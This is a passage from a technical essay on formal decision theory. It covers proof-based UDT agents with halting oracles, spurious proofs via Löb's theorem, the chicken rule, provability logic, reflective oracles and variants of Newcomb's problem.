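In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov use the oracle differently. The predictor is again an ordinary part of U that runs A, and the agent A uses the oracle to find out what a formal system S can prove about A and U. (This S is unrelated to the algorithm that Dai called S.) S is typically Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express claims about programs, including programs that query a halting oracle, because a number can encode a program's text, which turns "this program halts" into a claim about numbers.

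The agent searches for proofs of conditionals such as "if A returns ONE, U returns 1,000,000". Unlike conditional simulation, this search doesn't require finding every copy of A and replacing it. Soares and Fallenstein observe in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a proof about an action's outcome implicitly identifies the agent wherever it appears in the world. Like Slepnev's 2010 agent, A can therefore handle an `agent2()` that provably returns the same value as A.

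### Proofs that make themselves true

In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if S proves that A returns TWO, it also proves both "if A returns ONE, U returns 0" and "if A returns ONE, U returns 42". These conditionals are spurious because they follow only from the fact that A doesn't return ONE, and contain no information about what ONE would earn.

An agent without safeguards can make a spurious conditional true by acting on it. Suppose A tries the possible winnings in ascending order: $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. For each action, it records the first figure for which S proves the conditional. It returns the action with the higher figure, or TWO if the figures are equal. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses agents of this kind. The argument for Newcomb's problem has four steps.

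1. Suppose S proves that A returns TWO.
2. Then S proves that A doesn't return ONE, and therefore proves "if A returns ONE, U returns 0".
3. A tries $0 first and the oracle confirms that a proof exists, so A records $0 for ONE.
4. Whatever A records for TWO is at least $0, and ties go to TWO, so A returns TWO.

These four steps show only that *if* S proves that A returns TWO, then A returns TWO. But S contains enough arithmetic to carry out the same steps, so S also proves this conditional. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that A returns TWO.

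Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic. If S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true", then S can prove P. S can therefore prove the quoted sentence only for statements that it proves anyway. This is surprising because the sentence seems to mean only that S's proofs can be trusted, so one might expect S to prove it for every P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which quining makes possible. Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then P".

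1. If S proves L, then S also proves that it proves L, because a system this strong can verify any particular proof. Combining the two, S proves P.
2. S can carry out step 1 itself, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. By assumption, S proves "if S proves P, then P". So S proves "if S proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is L. S has therefore proved L, and by step 1 it proves P.

In Newcomb's problem, P is "A returns TWO". S proves it, so A records $0 for ONE and $1,000 for TWO, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Everything S proved is true, including "if A returns ONE, U returns 0", because A doesn't return ONE.

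If ties go to ONE instead, the same argument works in the opposite direction. S proves that A doesn't return TWO, and A records $0 for TWO and $1,000,000 for ONE. A takes one box, but its figure for TWO is wrong. The tie-breaking rule should be a trivial detail, but here it changes A's payoff by $999,000.

The same difficulty arises outside Newcomb's problem. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always finds a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5.

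### Attempts to filter out bad proofs

Slepnev's 2010 agent searched only for proofs up to a certain length. The programmer had to choose this limit, and nothing in U determined what it should be. Without a limit, the search might reach a spurious proof before the genuine one.

Looking at short proofs first helps in simple worlds, where the genuine proofs are very short. But Slepnev showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) how this can fail. Suppose that U runs a long computation before paying out $10. A genuine proof about the $10 has to work through that computation, but a spurious proof may be shorter because it only has to show that A never takes the action that leads there.

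The same post describes a malicious helper that searches for a proof of X, the statement that taking the $5 is best, and gives any proof it finds to the agent. The agent checks the proof and takes the $5 if it is valid. If X is provable, the helper finds a proof, the agent takes the $5, and X is true. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Checking the proof therefore doesn't stop the agent from taking the $5, because the proof is valid.

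Readers of the 2011 post suggested ignoring a conditional if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that its first half is false. Slepnev replied that somebody could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Another reader suggested assuming a small chance that A is a different program that acts at random, so that no action is ever ruled out. Slepnev agreed that this would work in Newcomb's problem if the random program replaced both calls to A together, but he thought that assumption was too strong. Demski and Garrabrant add that a little uncertainty often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

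### The chicken rule

Nesov's solution was to stop S from proving that A won't take a particular action. He had worked out a rule for this by April 2011 and put it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev proposed a thought experiment with an oracle later that year, Nesov pointed out that the rule worked much better there. The rule became known as "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

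The agent has three steps.

```
def A():
    # Step 1: chicken rule
    for option in [ONE, TWO]:
        if proves("A() != option"):
            return option

    # Step 2: find a provable value for each action
    winnings = {}
    for option in [ONE, TWO]:
        for u in [0, 1000, 1000000, 1001000]:
            if proves("if A() == option, then U() == u"):
                winnings[option] = u
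                break
        if option not in winnings:
            give_up()

    # Step 3: choose the best
    return best(winnings)
```

The function `proves` uses the halting oracle to check whether a search through all the proofs in S would ever find one for the given statement, so A needs no limit on proof length. In Slepnev's version, *u* can be any number, and the agent fails if it finds no value for some action.

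Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A returns ONE, U returns 1,000,000" and "if A returns TWO, U returns 1,000".

S can derive both from the text of U, without examining A's code. Both calls to A return the same action, so the opaque box is full in the first case and empty in the second.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then S proves no other value for either action.

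Suppose that S did prove another value, such as "if A returns ONE, U returns 42".

1. By Lemma 1, S also proves "if A returns ONE, U returns 1,000,000".
2. U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, and S can prove that 42 and 1,000,000 are different numbers.
3. So S proves that A's returning ONE would lead to a contradiction. S therefore proves that A doesn't return ONE.
4. In step 1 of its code, A asks whether S proves this. The oracle answers yes, and A returns ONE.
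5. S has proved something false, so S isn't sound.

Slepnev's post goes from the two values to "S proves that A doesn't return ONE" without spelling out steps 2 and 3, and at least one reader got stuck there. The argument for TWO is similar. If S proves that A doesn't return TWO, A returns TWO at the second check, unless it has already returned ONE at the first. Either way, A does something that S proved it wouldn't do.

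So if S is sound, neither check in step 1 succeeds. In step 2, A finds exactly one value for each action, $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,000 for TWO. In step 3 it returns ONE, so both of U's calls to A return ONE and A gets $1,000,000.

### Why S has to be sound

Slepnev originally wrote that a second value would make S inconsistent, meaning that S would prove both a statement and its negation. A reader called Misha pointed out that the argument shows only that S would be unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. If S proves that A doesn't return ONE and A then returns ONE, S has proved a false statement, but S is inconsistent only if it also proves that A returns ONE.

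A later calculation in the comments shows where this matters. If S proves that A doesn't return ONE, the action A checks first, then S can verify that it has proved this and follow A's code to the line that returns ONE. So S also proves that A returns ONE, which makes S inconsistent. The same argument fails for TWO, because S would first have to prove that A gets past the first check. That would require S to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

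A consistent but unsound S can make the agent lose the million. One example is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent because Peano arithmetic can't refute the axiom. But it proves its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent system proves every statement. It therefore proves that the first check in A's code succeeds and that A returns ONE, and hence that A doesn't return TWO. When A runs, the first check fails and the second succeeds, so A returns TWO and gets $1,000.

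### What A cannot prove about itself

If S is sound, we can prove that A returns ONE, but S can't prove this. If it could, it would also prove that A doesn't return TWO, and then A would return TWO. For similar reasons, S can't prove Lemma 2.

Slepnev's argument proves that A returns ONE, and therefore that A doesn't return TWO, without triggering the chicken rule. One reader thought the proof would trigger the rule and so undermine the argument, but A queries only S, whereas the argument assumes that S is sound and so belongs to a stronger system. If S is Peano arithmetic, for example, the standard axioms of set theory are enough. If A used set theory as S, the argument would need a still stronger system.

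The test for equal outputs failed when the prediction came from the unrelated program B, which always returns ONE. An agent that mistook B for its own copy took one box, and the matching outputs then seemed to confirm that B was a copy. S avoids this mistake because it can't prove what A returns, and so can't prove that the outputs match. It proves that U returns 1,000,000 if A returns ONE and 1,001,000 if A returns TWO, so A correctly takes both boxes.

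The model uses logical conditionals instead of causal ones, so S's conditional about TWO doesn't hold the contents of the box fixed. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept both lemmas and still reject step 3.

### Why nothing regresses

A passes statements about U, the predictor and itself to the oracle instead of running these programs, and each query takes one step. Each call to A makes seven queries: two for the chicken rule, three to find the $1,000,000 payoff for ONE, and two to find the $1,000 payoff for TWO. U calls A twice, so the whole problem takes fourteen queries and a few lines of ordinary computation.

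A asks the oracle whether certain proof-searching programs halt. These programs don't use the oracle themselves, even though the statements they try to prove are about A, which does. The oracle can therefore answer A's queries, although it can't decide in general whether programs that use it halt.

The predictor in U is right because it runs A with access to the same oracle. Both calls to A make the same seven oracle queries, get the same answers and return the same action. A predictor without the oracle couldn't do this, and one limited to proofs in S would find no proof of which action A takes.

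The chicken rule makes A a kind of diagonal agent, but A diagonalizes against S, which doesn't have to prove what A will do. If S is sound, it proves nothing about which action A takes, so the rule never applies.

Proofs can also replace simulation when two programs try to predict each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) describes FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that both cooperate, and they do. The same theorem cost the unprotected agent $999,000, but it is useful here because the self-fulfilling proof leads to the outcome both players want.

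### Trying the best outcome first

An agent can get the same protection without a separate chicken rule by searching in a different order. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether S proves that ONE leads to it, then whether S proves that TWO does, and returns the first action for which there is a proof. In Newcomb's problem, it finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000, so it moves on to $1,000,000, finds the proof for ONE and returns ONE.

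Suppose S proved that this agent doesn't return TWO. Then S would also prove the spurious conditional "if A returns TWO, U returns 1,001,000", and the agent would stop at the top of its list. If it returned TWO, S would have proved a falsehood. If it returned ONE, S would have proved that ONE yields $1,001,000, which is also false. A sound S therefore can't prove that the agent doesn't return TWO.

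If the programmer leaves $1,001,000 off the list because it can't happen, S proves that the agent returns ONE, and therefore also proves spurious conditionals about TWO. These do no harm, because the agent has already found a genuine proof of the best outcome on the list. In general, either S proves no spurious conditionals or the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

The unprotected agent failed because it tried the lowest figure first, which made an action that it provably wouldn't take look bad. If it tries the highest figure first, such an action looks as good as possible, so the agent takes either that action or another that does at least as well. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents that record one value per action and know their own search order, this is the only order that guarantees the best result. The first figure tried for every action must be at least as high as any possible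 outcome, which has the same effect as the chicken rule.

The protection applies only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the same procedure to advise a program that always takes the worst of three actions. S proves that this program doesn't take the middle action, and so proves that taking it would lead to the best outcome. If the procedure checks the middle action before the best one, it recommends the middle action. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling, and doubt that logical implication is the right way to describe what would have happened.

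### Provability logic

No computer can run the halting-oracle agent, but a computer can often work out what the agent would do. The method uses provability logic, which adds the symbol □ to ordinary logic, with □X meaning "Peano arithmetic proves X". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) applied this logic to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Benja Fallenstein then explained in *From halting oracles to modal logic* how to translate an agent and its world into this logic.

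Let *a* mean "A returns ONE" and *m* mean "U returns 1,000,000". In Newcomb's problem, the definition of U gives *m* ↔ *a*, where ↔ means "exactly when". Consider a simple agent that takes ONE if Peano arithmetic proves that ONE yields the million, and otherwise takes TWO. For this agent, *a* ↔ □(*a* → *m*), where □ means "Peano arithmetic proves that" and → means "if … then". Replacing *m* with *a* gives *a* ↔ □(*a* → *a*). Peano arithmetic proves *a* → *a*, so *a* is true and the agent takes one box.

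A solution to such a formula is a fixed point, just as a correct prediction was a fixed point of the response function, but the number of fixed points can differ. The agent that did as predicted had two. Its counterpart here takes ONE exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it will, so *a* ↔ □*a*, and by Löb's theorem, the only solution is that the agent takes ONE. The agent that did the opposite of what was predicted had no fixed point, but its counterpart has the formula *a* ↔ ¬□*a*, where ¬ means "not", which has a solution in which the agent takes ONE and Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

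The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, if *a* appears only inside boxes (□) on the right-hand side of the agent's formula. Fallenstein takes this condition to mean that an agent can't run the world it lives in and has to reason about it with proofs. The world can run the agent, so *a* may appear outside a box in U's formula.

A program can calculate the solution in a series of levels. At level 0, every statement of the form □X counts as true. At each later level, □X is true if X was true at all lower levels. As the levels rise, □X can change from true to false but never back, so the values must settle after a finite number of levels. The settled values are the ones that hold in reality.

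For the agent with the chicken rule, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

| Level | What counts as provable | What A does | U returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything, including "A doesn't return ONE" | ONE, by the chicken rule | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Whatever holds at level 0, including "A doesn't return TWO" | TWO, by the chicken rule | 1,000 |
| 2 | Whatever holds at levels 0 and 1 | ONE, because $1,000,000 beats $1,000 | 1,000,000 |
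| 3 and above | Whatever holds at all lower levels | ONE, for the same reason | 1,000,000 |

LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that efficiently calculates, without an oracle, what two agents of this kind do against each other. It can predict the behavior of agents that nobody could build, provided that their code translates into formulas of provability logic.

### What the model costs

No program can implement the oracle. A real agent could search for proofs up to some length, but that brings back the arbitrary limit that the oracle removed. Löb's theorem also has versions for proofs of limited length, so spurious proofs can affect such agents too. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best action, not provide a practical algorithm.

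A also depends on the soundness of S, which S can't prove. This is a mild assumption for Peano arithmetic, which few mathematicians doubt is sound, but a more demanding one when A needs a stronger system. Suppose ONE pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, TWO pays $10 if it is inconsistent, and each pays nothing otherwise. An agent that uses Peano arithmetic can't prove that ONE pays $10, but it can if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a strong enough consistency axiom always suffices for worlds in provability logic whose payoffs provably depend only on the agent's action, and that the result should also hold for agents with the chicken rule.

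In other worlds, some action may have no provable value under any such axiom. If the outcome depends on chance, S can't prove a single value for it. The same problem can arise when the outcome depends on another agent. Two identical agents with the chicken rule cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but if the agents differ only in which action they check first in step 1, neither finds a provable value for every action, and both give up. A reader suggested treating an action without a provable value as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then run, but he wouldn't call its choice optimal because he had no good solution for games between different agents.

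Even when S proves a value for every action, the values can be misleading. In the table, A takes TWO only at level 1, because of the chicken rule. S's conditional about TWO therefore describes the result of an action that A provably doesn't take. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because U depends only on the action. But suppose that ONE pays $5 and TWO pays $10, except that TWO pays nothing if S proves that the agent won't take it. Since S is sound, it can't prove this about an agent that takes TWO, so an agent that simply returned TWO would get $10. The agent with the chicken rule finds a proof that TWO pays nothing, so it takes ONE and gets $5.

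Benson-Tilsen's more general reservation is that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether such an agent would keep the chicken rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

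## Simulating each action with a randomised oracle

A halting oracle can't in general answer questions about programs that consult it, and the agent built on one gives up when its winnings depend on chance. A reflective oracle, introduced by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano in *Reflective Oracles*, handles both cases. It answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs, even when those programs query the same oracle. Any program can query it, including the agent, whereas only U could query the opaque oracle.

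### What the oracle must answer

Consider programs that can flip coins and that return either ONE or TWO. The query `oracle(M, p)` asks whether the program M returns TWO with probability greater than *p*. The oracle returns TWO for yes and ONE for no, so an agent can use the answer directly as its action. (The papers write 1 and 0.)

Suppose M halts with probability 1, and let *x* be the probability that M returns TWO when it runs with this oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets three conditions for every such M and every fraction *p* from 0 to 1:

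- If *x* is greater than *p*, it returns TWO.
- If *x* is less than *p*, it returns ONE.
- If *x* equals *p*, it may return either, with any probabilities.

Each call uses fresh randomness, so two calls with the same query can get different answers when *x* equals *p*.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a version of the oracle that always returns an answer, even for programs that never stop. Suppose a program returns TWO with probability 0.3, returns ONE with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return TWO for any *p* below 0.3 and ONE for any *p* above 0.5. For values in between, it may return either.

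The diagonal agent now looks like this:

```
def D():
    if oracle(D, 1/2) == ONE:
        return TWO
    else:
        return ONE
```

As before, D makes any fixed answer wrong. Now let the oracle return TWO with probability *y*, so that D returns TWO with probability 1 − *y*. If *y* is below ½, D returns TWO more than half the time, so the oracle should always return TWO. If *y* is above ½, D returns TWO less than half the time, so the oracle should never return TWO. That leaves only *y* = ½. As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle must answer this query TWO with probability ½.

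When queried about D, the oracle always returns TWO at a threshold of 0.49 and always returns ONE at 0.51. A program can therefore find the probability of each of D's actions to any precision, but not which action D will take on a given run. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes the same query as D, the oracle answers each of them with a separate coin flip, so the prediction is right half the time and D averages $500,500.

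### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof in *Reflective Oracles* uses an infinite table that lists the probability that the oracle returns TWO for each query and the probability that each program returns TWO. A rule then revises the table. If the queried program's probability is above the query's threshold, the oracle's revised answer is certain to be TWO, and if it is below, ONE. If the two are equal, the revised answer can be TWO with any probability. The rule also updates each program's probability by following the program for one step. For a coin flip, it averages the probabilities for the two states that the flip can lead to. For an oracle call, it averages the probabilities for the two states that the answers can lead to, weighted by the table's current probability of each answer.

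A table that counts as a revision of itself is a fixed point, and it describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that a fixed point exists. This depends on the oracle being able to randomise. For D, the revised answer jumps from TWO to ONE as the old probability passes ½, so there would be no fixed point if the rule also required a definite answer at ½. Because the rule allows every probability there, ½ can be revised to ½, which gives the fixed point.

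This proof doesn't show how to find the table. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that for any query, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges on the oracle's probability. They compare the program to an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and use its current guess, but without knowing how close that guess is.

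At stage *k*, their program considers tables that cover only the first *k* queries, with every probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. It can check each table in finite time by running the programs in those queries for at most *k* steps each. The tables form a tree, and the program searches for a branch on which every table passes the check and refines the one before it.

A diagonal agent could run this procedure for a fixed time and do the opposite of the resulting guess. That agent is an ordinary program with a definite output, so the oracle is still right about it, even though the early guess is wrong.

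Leike and colleagues also show that no program can use reflective oracles as halting oracles. A program that could do this could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about that program and then do the opposite with certainty, making the oracle wrong. Because the oracle can randomise, its answers lack the information a program would need to decide halting.

### Causal agents and Nash equilibria

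An agent could estimate what each action earns by running the world many times and taking the average. But if the world contains other agents that do the same, they may run each other forever. *Reflective Oracles* avoids this with a helper program, E, that turns the comparison into a probability. E runs the world once with each action and returns TWO with probability

½ + (winnings for TWO − winnings for ONE) / 2,002,000.

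In Newcomb's problem, the two figures can differ by at most $1,001,000 in either direction, so a divisor of twice that amount keeps the result between 0 and 1. If TWO earns more on average, E returns TWO more than half the time. The agent A then needs only one line, `return oracle(E, 1/2)`. A makes one query, so other programs can safely run it.

The causal version of E replaces only A's own action and leaves the other agents' calls unchanged. If several agents work this way, each takes an action that is best given the probabilities with which the others actually act. Together they therefore play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both players' queries fall exactly on ½, and the oracle's random answers determine which side each player shows. Conversely,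 for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can make the same query as the agent:

```
def U(oracle):
    prediction = oracle(E, 1/2)      # the predictor's query
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == ONE else 0

    action = oracle(E, 1/2)          # the line that makes up A
    return opaque + (1000 if action == TWO else 0)
```

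Causal E leaves the first query unchanged. TWO earns $1,000 more whatever the forecast, so E returns TWO with probability ½ + 1,000/2,002,000, or about 0.5005. Because this is above ½, both queries return TWO, the opaque box is empty, and A gets $1,000. Every reflective oracle gives the same result. A could have known that the forecast would be perfect, but its calculation cannot use that fact. The same agent defects against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

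Learning doesn't change this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the equilibrium result to players who start out uncertain about each other's strategies, and in some cases about the game itself, and who learn as they play. These players converge on play close to a Nash equilibrium. But each player starts by assuming that the others' strategies are independent of one another and of its own, and that assumption fails when the other player is a predictor running the same query.

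Choosing a better oracle doesn't help the causal agent either. Where several fixed points exist, a reflective oracle may settle on any of them. The *cooperative oracles introduction* proposes an oracle that picks one that is roughly Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This would help a lot for an agent that does as predicted, with the single line `return oracle(A, 1/2)`, because its fixed points are ONE, TWO and an even mixture, and the cooperative oracle would select ONE. But the causal agent's only fixed point in Newcomb's problem is TWO, so the cooperative oracle would have to select it.

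### Masking one answer

Taylor designed an agent that keeps A's single line but changes what E compares. Her E runs U with a masked oracle, which gives a fixed answer to one chosen query and passes all others to the real oracle.

```
def E(oracle):
    if_one = U(mask(oracle, (E, 1/2), ONE))
    if_two = U(mask(oracle, (E, 1/2), TWO))

    p = 1/2 + (if_two - if_one) / 2002000
    return TWO if random() < p else ONE
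```

1. With the answer masked to ONE, both queries in U return ONE. The box is full, and U returns 1,000,000.
2. With the answer masked to TWO, both queries return TWO. The box is empty, and U returns 1,000.
3. The difference for TWO against ONE is −$999,000. Divided by 2,002,000, this is about −0.499.
4. E therefore returns TWO with probability 0.5 − 0.499, or about 0.001.
5. A asks the real oracle whether this probability is above ½. The oracle returns ONE, and A takes one box.

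The predictor's query in the real U also returns ONE, so A gets $1,000,000. E causes no infinite regress, even though it contains its own name and runs a world that mentions E, because the mask answers both queries in U at once.

This is conditional simulation without editing any source code. E never searches the text of U for copies of A. Any part of the world that makes this query while U is running gets the masked answer, even if it is nested several programs deep. In the prisoner's dilemma against itself, the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Masking only the second query in U would instead produce the causal agent, which takes both boxes.

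### One query away

The mask matches only the exact query `oracle(E, 1/2)`, so it misses a predictor that calls `oracle(A, 1/2)` instead. This predictor's forecast is just as accurate, since A only returns the oracle's answer about E. But its query reaches the real oracle, which answers according to what A does without a mask, so the forecast is the same in both of E's runs. TWO therefore earns $1,000 more, E returns TWO with probability 0.5005, and A takes both boxes.

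A predictor can bypass the mask without a second program by querying the oracle about E with a threshold of 0.4 instead of ½.

| Predictor's query | E's figure for ONE | E's figure for TWO | Probability that E returns TWO | Result in the real U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(E, 1/2)` | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.001 | takes ONE, gets $1,000,000 |
| `(A, 1/2)` | $0 | $1,000 | 0.5005 | takes TWO, gets $1,000 |
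| `(E, 0.4)` | $0 | $1,000 | 0.5005 | takes TWO, gets $1,000 |

Agents that edit source code also fail to recognise disguised copies of themselves, but here a different number in the query can be enough to disguise a copy. Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, called the formalism unsatisfactory because the agent acts as if its decision determines only what exact copies of itself do.

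### Repairing the mask

However, a masked oracle need not be reflective. In the version of U where the agent succeeds, E returns TWO about once in a thousand runs, so the correct answer to `(E, 1/2)` is ONE, and the mask that returns TWO is wrong about E. It is also wrong about A. A returns TWO when it runs with this mask, but the mask still answers ONE to `(A, 1/2)`, because it changes only the answer to `(E, 1/2)` and not the answers that depend on it.

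One could try to fix this with a fully reflective oracle that gives the altered answer about E, but such an oracle may not exist, because it would have to be right about everything and also report an action the agent won't take. If a program always returns ONE, no reflective oracle can return TWO when asked about it at a threshold of ½. The same is true of E whenever TWO earns less than ONE, because E then returns TWO less than half the time. The chicken rule deals with a similar problem for proofs, but it has no obvious counterpart here.

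A weaker repair is always available. *Reflective Oracles* proves that an oracle can have arbitrary fixed answers to any set of queries and still be reflective on all the others. The agent could fix the answer to `(E, 1/2)` and require correct answers to everything else. The answer about A must then also change, because A returns whatever the oracle returns about E. With the predictor that asks about A, the two figures return to $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the agent takes one box.

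This doesn't handle the predictor that asks about E at a threshold of 0.4. The answer it gets has to be correct about E, and E overrides the altered answer in both of its runs, so the forecast need not change with the action. If it stays the same, TWO again yields $1,000 more.

The theorem also doesn't determine which repaired oracle to use when there are several. Suppose an unrelated program B fills the opaque box exactly when it returns ONE, and B's only line is `return oracle(B, 1/2)`. B can consistently return ONE, return TWO, or return each half the time. The repaired oracle for ONE might have B returning ONE, while the repaired oracle for TWO has B returning TWO. E would then get $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,000 for TWO, so A would return ONE and give up $1,000 even though its choice doesn't affect the box. To avoid this, the agent needs a rule, which the theorem doesn't supply, for keeping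 the repaired oracle as close as possible to the real one.

### Treating the action as evidence

Most recent work on agents with reflective oracles leaves the oracle's answers unchanged and has the agent condition on its own action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Reflective oracles let such an agent consider worlds that contain the agent itself. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's and cooperates.

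These agents give more initial weight to worlds with short descriptions, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents. They therefore expect some similarity before they have observed any, and don't need to find copies in anybody's code. In Newcomb's problem, it wouldn't matter to such an agent whether the predictor asks about E or about A, because the forecast matches the action either way. However, this is evidential reasoning, so anyone defending it has to explain why it doesn't also recommend giving up smoking in the lesion problem.

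A further difficulty with conditioning is that the agent's action is evidence about the forecast only while the agent is unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose the agent knows that it takes ONE with probability 0.999, and the predictor independently draws its forecast with the same probability. The action then carries no information about the forecast, and the box is full with probability 0.999 whichever action the agent takes. ONE is worth $999,000 on average and TWO is worth $1,000,000, so even an evidential agent prefers TWO.

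Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, raises a closely related question: what happens when an agent that conditions on its action reads its own source code? It would presumably become certain of what it will do, and would then have to condition on something that can't happen. This agent never assigns probability zero to any finite history, so it never divides by zero, but Wyeth leaves open what happens as the probability of an action gets very close to zero. He also suspects that games against copies require a specially chosen cooperative oracle, which he hadn't yet studied.

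Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show that such an agent does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself to act well later. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take. He illustrates a failure of self-trust with an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island. She stays on the shore because she isn't sure she would choose to swim once in the water, so she never finds out whether she would.

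A long record of past games would help with part of this. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies an ideal predictor that weighs every hypothesis a program with a reflective oracle can express, and favours the simpler ones. It can learn that every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, even if no program could generate the other bits. If the sequence alternates between an agent's actions and the forecasts of those actions, the predictor can learn that they match without modelling how the agent chooses. But it can learn this only for actions the agent has taken. If the agent has taken ONE in every game, the rule that the forecast is always ONE fits the record as well as the rule that the forecast matches the action, but the payoffs they predict for TWO differ by a million dollars.

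All of these agents also assume unlimited computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends the reflective version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, largely because a limit-computable oracle gives it an anytime algorithm. But the paper says the model's main weakness is that it has no limit on computation. An agent that stops the algorithm early has only a guess at the oracle's answer, and a predictor with more time may already have a better guess.

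## When the agent can out-compute the predictor

A predictor with more computing power than the agent is easy to keep reliable, because the agent can't finish running it. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent, so it forecasts the agent's choice from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can run the predictor in full.

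Once the agent has run the predictor, it knows the forecast. It gives that forecast probability 1 whichever action it considers, so TWO is worth $1,000 more and the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can work this out without running anything, because it only has to know that the agent will discover the forecast and treat it as fixed. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, as the agent's simulation shows, and the agent gets $1,000.

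This case involves no contradiction, and every program halts. The agent's response function is "always TWO", as it is for an agent that reasons by dominance in front of transparent boxes, so TWO is the only correct prediction. But this agent did not have to compute the prediction, and it lost the million because it did. An agent too simple to simulate anything, such as `return ONE`, gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes anyway, so the case is mainly a problem for theories that are supposed to recommend ONE.

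### Short proofs against long ones

Slepnev turned the problem into a pair of programs in 2011, in the oldest of the posts that LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists. Both programs search for proofs, but the agent's search goes much further. One way to write them is:

```
def predictor():
    if search(N, "A() == ONE"):          # proofs of up to N symbols
        return ONE
    return TWO

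def A():
    for u in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:    # best outcome first
        for option in [ONE, TWO]:
            if search(M, "if A() == option, then U() == u"):
                return option
    return TWO
```

Both searches use the same sound formal system S. The agent tries the best outcome first, which keeps spurious conditionals from misleading it. *M* is exponentially larger than *N*, so the agent's search covers any proof that records the predictor's run line by line.

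1. The predictor checks a finite number of proofs and stops. S can therefore prove what the predictor returns, and A's search is long enough to use that proof.
2. If the predictor returns ONE, S proves that the opaque box is full, and so that TWO yields $1,001,000. A takes TWO.
3. If the predictor returns TWO, S proves that the box is empty, and so that ONE yields nothing and TWO yields $1,000. A takes TWO.
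4. A takes TWO in either case. Since S is sound, it has no proof that A returns ONE, so the predictor finds none and leaves the box empty.

Replacing *M* with a limit *K* far below *N* weakens the agent. Let *N* be 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>, and let *K* be a million. A's whole run is now short enough that the predictor's search covers a proof recording it. So if A returns ONE, the predictor will find a proof of this and fill the box. This implication can be proved in S without working out what A does, and a million symbols should be plenty. A therefore finds a proof that ONE yields $1,000,000.

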